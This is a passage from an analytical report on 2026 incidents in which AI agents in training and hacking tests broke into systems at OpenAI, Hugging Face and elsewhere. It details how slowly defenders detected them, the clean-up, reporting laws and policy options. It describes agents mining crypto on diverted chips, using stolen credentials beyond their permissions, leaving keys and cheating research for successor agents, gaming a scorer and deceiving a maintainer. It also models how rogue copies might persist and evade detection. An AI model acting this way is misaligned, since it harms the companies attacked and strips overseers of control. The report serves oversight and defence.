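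The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted chips from training to mining and, in one case, opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

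No prompt asked for this behaviour, and the tasks did not require it. The researchers call it an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools. It is harder to dismiss as something testers provoked because it did not occur in a hacking test with the model's filters switched off.

The mining is still weak evidence that a model could support itself. The paper does not report how much the agent mined, how long the mining lasted, or who would have received the money. It also does not reproduce the logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent had any plan for the proceeds or was repeating something it had learned from code on the internet. Mining on chips that Alibaba had already paid for would be profitable at almost any rate of return, whereas a model that rented its chips would need to earn more than the rent.

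OpenAI's agents did not need to pay for anything in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used someone else's account on an unnamed storage service from 9 to 13 July to hold stolen credentials, attack files and replies from other systems. They got into the account with a credential that was already publicly exposed. They also connected the cloud container they had taken over from a Modal customer to Hugging Face's private network, which let them reach data that Hugging Face's network controls would otherwise have protected.

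OpenAI reports only that the agents used these resources for storage, connections and running commands. Although the agents had gained access to machines at several companies, the models still ran on OpenAI's chips and had nowhere else to run. The attack therefore slowed when many of the runs ended on 12 July.

### Access that outlives the agents

The agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July ran on a different model from the earlier agents. They started with material the earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, which anyone on the network could read without logging in. The material included a protected key, the means to unlock it, and code for using the key to create administrator credentials. The key still worked six days after the earlier agents had obtained it.

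OpenAI points out that the agents could create a new credential at any time, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. Deleting an account that an agent had made would not have been enough while the key still worked. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, ended six workloads that models had started, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

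OpenAI doesn't suggest that the earlier agents had left the key for a successor, but in AISI's tests the same month, one agent deliberately left accounts and instructions for others. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical findings, reports that a model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used an account that a Mythos 5 agent had created. Ending the runs did not delete the accounts or the files on GitHub, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them.

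Agents can hand over unfinished work as well as access. Greenblatt and his colleagues describe an agent that started the main July message board. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived, and the first gave it a file of research on how to cheat the scorer. The second agent later became the first's designated successor and the most important coordinator on the board. Such a handover works only as long as the notes survive and someone keeps starting new agents.

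This kind of persistence would matter even if no model copied itself. A developer might end every run, only for the next batch of agents it started for its own research to continue where the last had stopped. The agents wouldn't need stolen weights or an income, because the developer would be paying for their computing. Withdrawing the model that first broke in might not help, since an agent running on another model could use the same key.

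Whether access is passed on repeatedly depends on how long it lasts and how many agents come near it. Suppose that *n* new agents a day could reach some leftover access, that each has a chance *u* of finding it, using it and leaving something usable behind, and that the access works for *L* days. On average, it will lead to

*nuL*

further cases. With 1,000 agents a day, a chance of one in 10,000 and access that lasts six days, the result is 0.6, so the chain will probably die out. If the access lasts 30 days, the result is 3, and the chain can grow. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But they show why cancelling old credentials promptly could stop a chain even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

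The public cases involve only one or a few such handovers. The conditions also favoured handovers, because the agents were working on hacking tests and had good reason to use any access they found. An agent repairing the ticket company's payment page might find the same key and have no use for it. It seems more likely to use a key that gives access to the payment records it needs, and it might do so regardless of who left the key there.

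### From borrowed days to lasting independence

Agents used the storage account for five days, and the leftover key still worked after six. These cases show that a few days of borrowed access are possible without any money, but not how long an agent could last if it tried, because they were not attempts to survive. To stay independent, an agent would have to keep finding new resources as old ones disappeared, for months or years, while people were looking for it.

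In September 2025, Grey and Segerie named three barriers that models had not yet overcome: passing identity checks, setting up deployments that last, and getting past realistic security. The July agents got past realistic security at Hugging Face. Mythos 5's trouble with the phone number suggests that identity checks still hinder models, although it found an easy way around that one. Evidence about lasting deployments is the weakest. Air and colleagues' demonstration ran across four countries for less than three hours, on machines the researchers provided.

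A long-running deployment also needs maintenance, because software breaks, disks fill up and hosting companies change their systems. Grey and Segerie cite a test in which GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas replication was estimated to require weeks of work. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a low failure rate adds up over time. If a copy had one serious fault a week and fixed 95% of them, it would have only a 7% chance of lasting a year (0.95<sup>52</sup>). At 99%, the chance would be 59%. Several copies could repair one another, so a group might last much longer than any one copy, provided they did not all fail for the same reason.

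Account closures work in a similar way. Suppose a rogue model ran ten groups of copies under separate accounts, and each group had a 50% chance of surviving the year. If each group's survival were independent of the others', the chance of losing all ten would be about 0.1%. But copies of one model will probably make similar mistakes and leave similar traces, so a company that recognised one group might quickly find the others. If the groups either all survived or all failed, the chance of losing all ten would be 50%.

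The July agents relied on a shared storage account, which helped to expose them. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the account, and Hugging Face had seen the same account in its own investigation. These findings helped the two companies establish that they were looking at the same attack. A more careful group might have used separate accounts, but its members would have found it harder to share their discoveries.

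Competition is another obstacle, though the evidence for this is almost entirely indirect. A rogue model selling its work would have to compete for customers with companies that buy chips in bulk and offer newer models every few months. It couldn't easily train a better version of itself without far more hardware than it needed to run. Over time, its services might lose value while its costs stayed about the same. Theft would avoid some of this competition, but would give more people a reason to look for the model.

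On present evidence, running for months outside the developer's control looks much harder than the break-ins of July 2026. This applies to a model that has to find its own hardware, not to a rogue deployment inside an AI company. METR's later work has concentrated on rogue deployments inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026.

The mining at Alibaba shows that an agent can use a company's chips without authorisation, at least for a while. A company can also overlook a running model while searching its own systems. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. It had been receiving little traffic, and OpenAI does not suggest that any agent had started it.

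## Would defenders notice and remove it in time?

All the agents in the publicly known incidents of 2026 eventually stopped, some because defenders shut them down and others because their runs ended. But defenders often took a long time to realise what had happened. These cases may make defenders look better than they are, because they exclude any rogue deployment that nobody has noticed.

| Where the agents acted | Activity began | Defenders recognised it | Gap |
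|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's internal systems | 11 July | 13 July | 2 days |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's package server, first takeover | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet, before the Hugging Face attack | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Anthropic's tests in April | April | July | about 3 months |
| Anthropic's test in January | January | August | about 7 months |

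### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents first gained administrator access to the package server, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop.

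The defenders may have been used to strange network activity from agents that were supposed to be hacking. The agents kept their access for another eight days, until their own traffic crashed the server.

OpenAI also failed to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI contacted it again about Hugging Face credentials found while investigating a separate alert. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

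Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them responsibly was in doubt. According to OpenAI's later report, the company had noticed parts of the activity, but the people who saw the early signs did not get the tests stopped permanently.

The separate alert had come at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were taking over a research cluster at OpenAI. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read the 956 stored secrets and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. Much of that day's damage therefore happened after OpenAI's monitoring had raised the alert.

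AISI responded much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and the team running the test started reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. AISI admits that it found them through general security monitoring, and that monitoring the test in real time could have caught them sooner. An agent set off the alert by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed for longer if it hadn't.

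Anthropic had no such alert. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents, which might otherwise have taken even longer to find. Some monitors would have missed at least one of the 2026 incidents even if they had been running.

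### How Hugging Face found the agents

Hugging Face acted faster than the company whose agents were attacking it. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's live systems early on Saturday 11 July. The company's security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, about two and a half days after the first theft.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that separates real threats from routine noise in security data with connecting the signals that together revealed the break-in. The company's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is less flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm, several layers of defence had produced signals, but the company did not raise their severity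 as it should have, so nobody had a full picture while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack, most of which failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the route that worked. A large group of agents is easier to notice than a single careful intruder, but defenders may find it harder to tell which of its actions matter.

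A developer watching its own agents has a similar problem. Suppose it runs 30,000 agents and three of them break into something. If a monitor catches 95% of real break-ins and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs, it will produce about 150 false alarms and three real ones, so only about one alert in 50 would be real. These numbers are invented, but they show how staff could get used to dismissing alerts from a fairly accurate monitor. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

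### Getting the agents out

Ending a run doesn't cancel the passwords an agent has copied or delete the accounts it has made. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials it knew were exposed. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Relying on that search alone could have left the rest usable. Hugging Face decoded them and also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It used AI agents to analyse the logs, which took hours instead of the usual days.

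The company also had to check what the agents had left behind. They had gained the ability to change its source code, so it compared its published software with trusted records and found no tampering.

OpenAI had to clean up twice because agents were back on the internet less than two days after it rebuilt the package server on 5 and 6 July. It had treated the problem mainly as a break-in to one server, and its leaders had not realized that agents were working together, so they let the same research model return to the same kind of test.

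The second clean-up was much broader. From 20 July, OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely, deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and revoked credentials. It wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It later removed the package server from that research environment. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the research model and any models derived from it, and moved their weights to restricted storage.

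OpenAI overlooked one checkpoint, or saved version of a model. It was still running on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down. OpenAI had been looking for copies on its own machines, about as favourable a situation as a defender could hope for.

OpenAI says it removed "known footholds", and nobody outside the company has published a check for unknown ones. There is no public evidence that anything survived, but the available evidence is too limited to rule it out.

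### What developers have changed

Since the incidents, OpenAI has focused on making agents easier to track and quicker to stop. It is using several independent barriers to separate high-risk tests from the internet and from one another. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to all work in which a model uses tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test kept running unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

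An hour may be fast enough for an attack like the one in July, when the agents gained administrator access across several clusters almost 13 hours after running their first command at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a system improved after an incident should do well on that incident. It would be more convincing if the system caught kinds of misbehaviour its builders hadn't seen.

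OpenAI also plans to regularly attack its research systems with its own models, and to plant false targets that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is building a tool that can stop every test of a given kind at once, so that people who notice a problem can end it quickly.

Anthropic now has a system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It had begun other precautions in April, before the incidents, reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data and blocking unapproved outgoing traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this earlier work, especially those run by outside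 testers.

AISI is adding live monitoring too. It will require staff to justify giving a hacking test access to the internet, and it is auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. These audits matter because Anthropic's experience suggests that incidents can stay hidden in transcripts for months.

### Who gets to investigate

Outsiders can't easily check whether these changes work. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents and, according to The Decoder, expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days on its premises.

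OpenAI's limits on the investigation ruled out most questions about the defenders. The investigators could not assess the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, how the company had handled the incident, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also cut non-public information from their report.

Some of these limits have reasonable explanations. OpenAI was still investigating, and it has trade secrets to protect. The investigators could not run the main model, but OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators say the company was forthcoming, and they call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

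Critics object that OpenAI could present the investigation as independent while deciding what it covered. They would prefer something like an air-crash investigation, where the investigators decide what to examine and publish. That would be much better for questions about a company's own mistakes. A company has an interest in limiting those questions, and METR can't easily insist on them because it depends on voluntary cooperation.

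Investigating quickly also matters, because evidence can change. The investigators' copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained enough access to OpenAI's systems to alter it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had done so but could not rule it out. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records they reviewed contained small alterations agents had made as experiments, and the AI reviewers had missed some others. An investigator who arrived months later might have to rely on records that the agents had been able to edit.

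AISI and Anthropic have also asked METR for independent reviews. So far, outsiders have examined the July agents' behaviour more thoroughly than the defenders' response, so much of the evidence about detection still comes from the organisations that were slow to detect the problem.

### Which incidents companies must report

The main reporting laws would probably not have covered most of these incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

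The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, where "catastrophic" means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
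- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the deception category could apply. The July agents did try to deceive OpenAI's automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive its human reviewers. Lawyers could argue over whether a scorer counts as "monitoring" and whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's deception in the AISI test fits the definition less well because the model deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

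The wording also leaves out much of what this report covers. If a model copied its weights to an outside machine and ran there quietly without hurting anyone, the first category would not apply. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also used the kind of deception the law describes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The July attack would have fitted that description much better. Lawmakers later amended the act to use definitions close to California's, so the same incidents would probably fall outside it.

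The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best fit. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. The code expressly counts cyberattacks and a model's exfiltration of its own weights as such breaches. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like one, though a company might dispute whether a smaller breach was "serious". A company might also argue that the code does not cover a research model it never released, but OpenAI would find that harder to argue here because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, was also involved.

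None of these deadlines would have helped find an incident sooner, because they start only when the developer learns of it. Even if Anthropic had reported its January break-in the day it discovered it, the report would have come seven months after it happened. A law aimed at this problem would have to require monitoring or regular searches of old transcripts, as well as prompt reporting.

Criminal law may not fill the gap. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of hand. One difference is that Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean it to do so much damage. Much of the act depends on intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone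 at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

### Which remedy should come first

The three views lead to different priorities among three responses: isolation and careful use of credentials, alignment training, and slower development. Few people have explicitly ranked all three responses, but the arguments for each view suggest an order.

People who think weak infrastructure is already a route to loss of control tend to prioritize slowing development. They want better isolation now, but mainly to gain time, because they expect more capable agents to find ways around it. Axios wrote in September that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. This group considers alignment training essential but not yet reliable enough to justify building much more capable models. Some in the group are less pessimistic about security, including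 Cotra, who said that a dramatic improvement in it would change her forecast.

People who regard the incidents as ordinary security failures give top priority to isolation and credentials. They can point out that a better design would have removed the opportunities that OpenAI's shared credential and connected package server gave its agents. They rank alignment training second, as an extra layer that might fail, and slower development last. Schneier thinks pausing research would be futile because similar models will be freely available anyway.

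If human attackers are the nearer danger, protecting credentials, checking plug-ins and quickly cancelling stolen access matter even more. Slower development might delay attackers' use of large groups of capable agents, but only if it also held back freely available models. Alignment training probably matters least, because an attacker can choose a model that refuses less or retrain one. People who see human attackers as the nearer danger would also want defenders to have capable models ready. Hugging Face recommends setting one up before an attack, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked its investigation.

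Developers have had to slow down to do the other two. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to look for tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features. None of this prevented Mythos 5's behaviour in July, but Anthropic suspects that its work on training tasks prevented worse incidents.

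A company can make pauses like these by itself. Slowing the whole field is harder because a developer that stops alone may fall behind. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". People who hold the other two views could support a short pause to repair test environments without accepting that. Once the repairs were finished, the first group would still want to hold back more capable models, while the others would see much less reason to wait.
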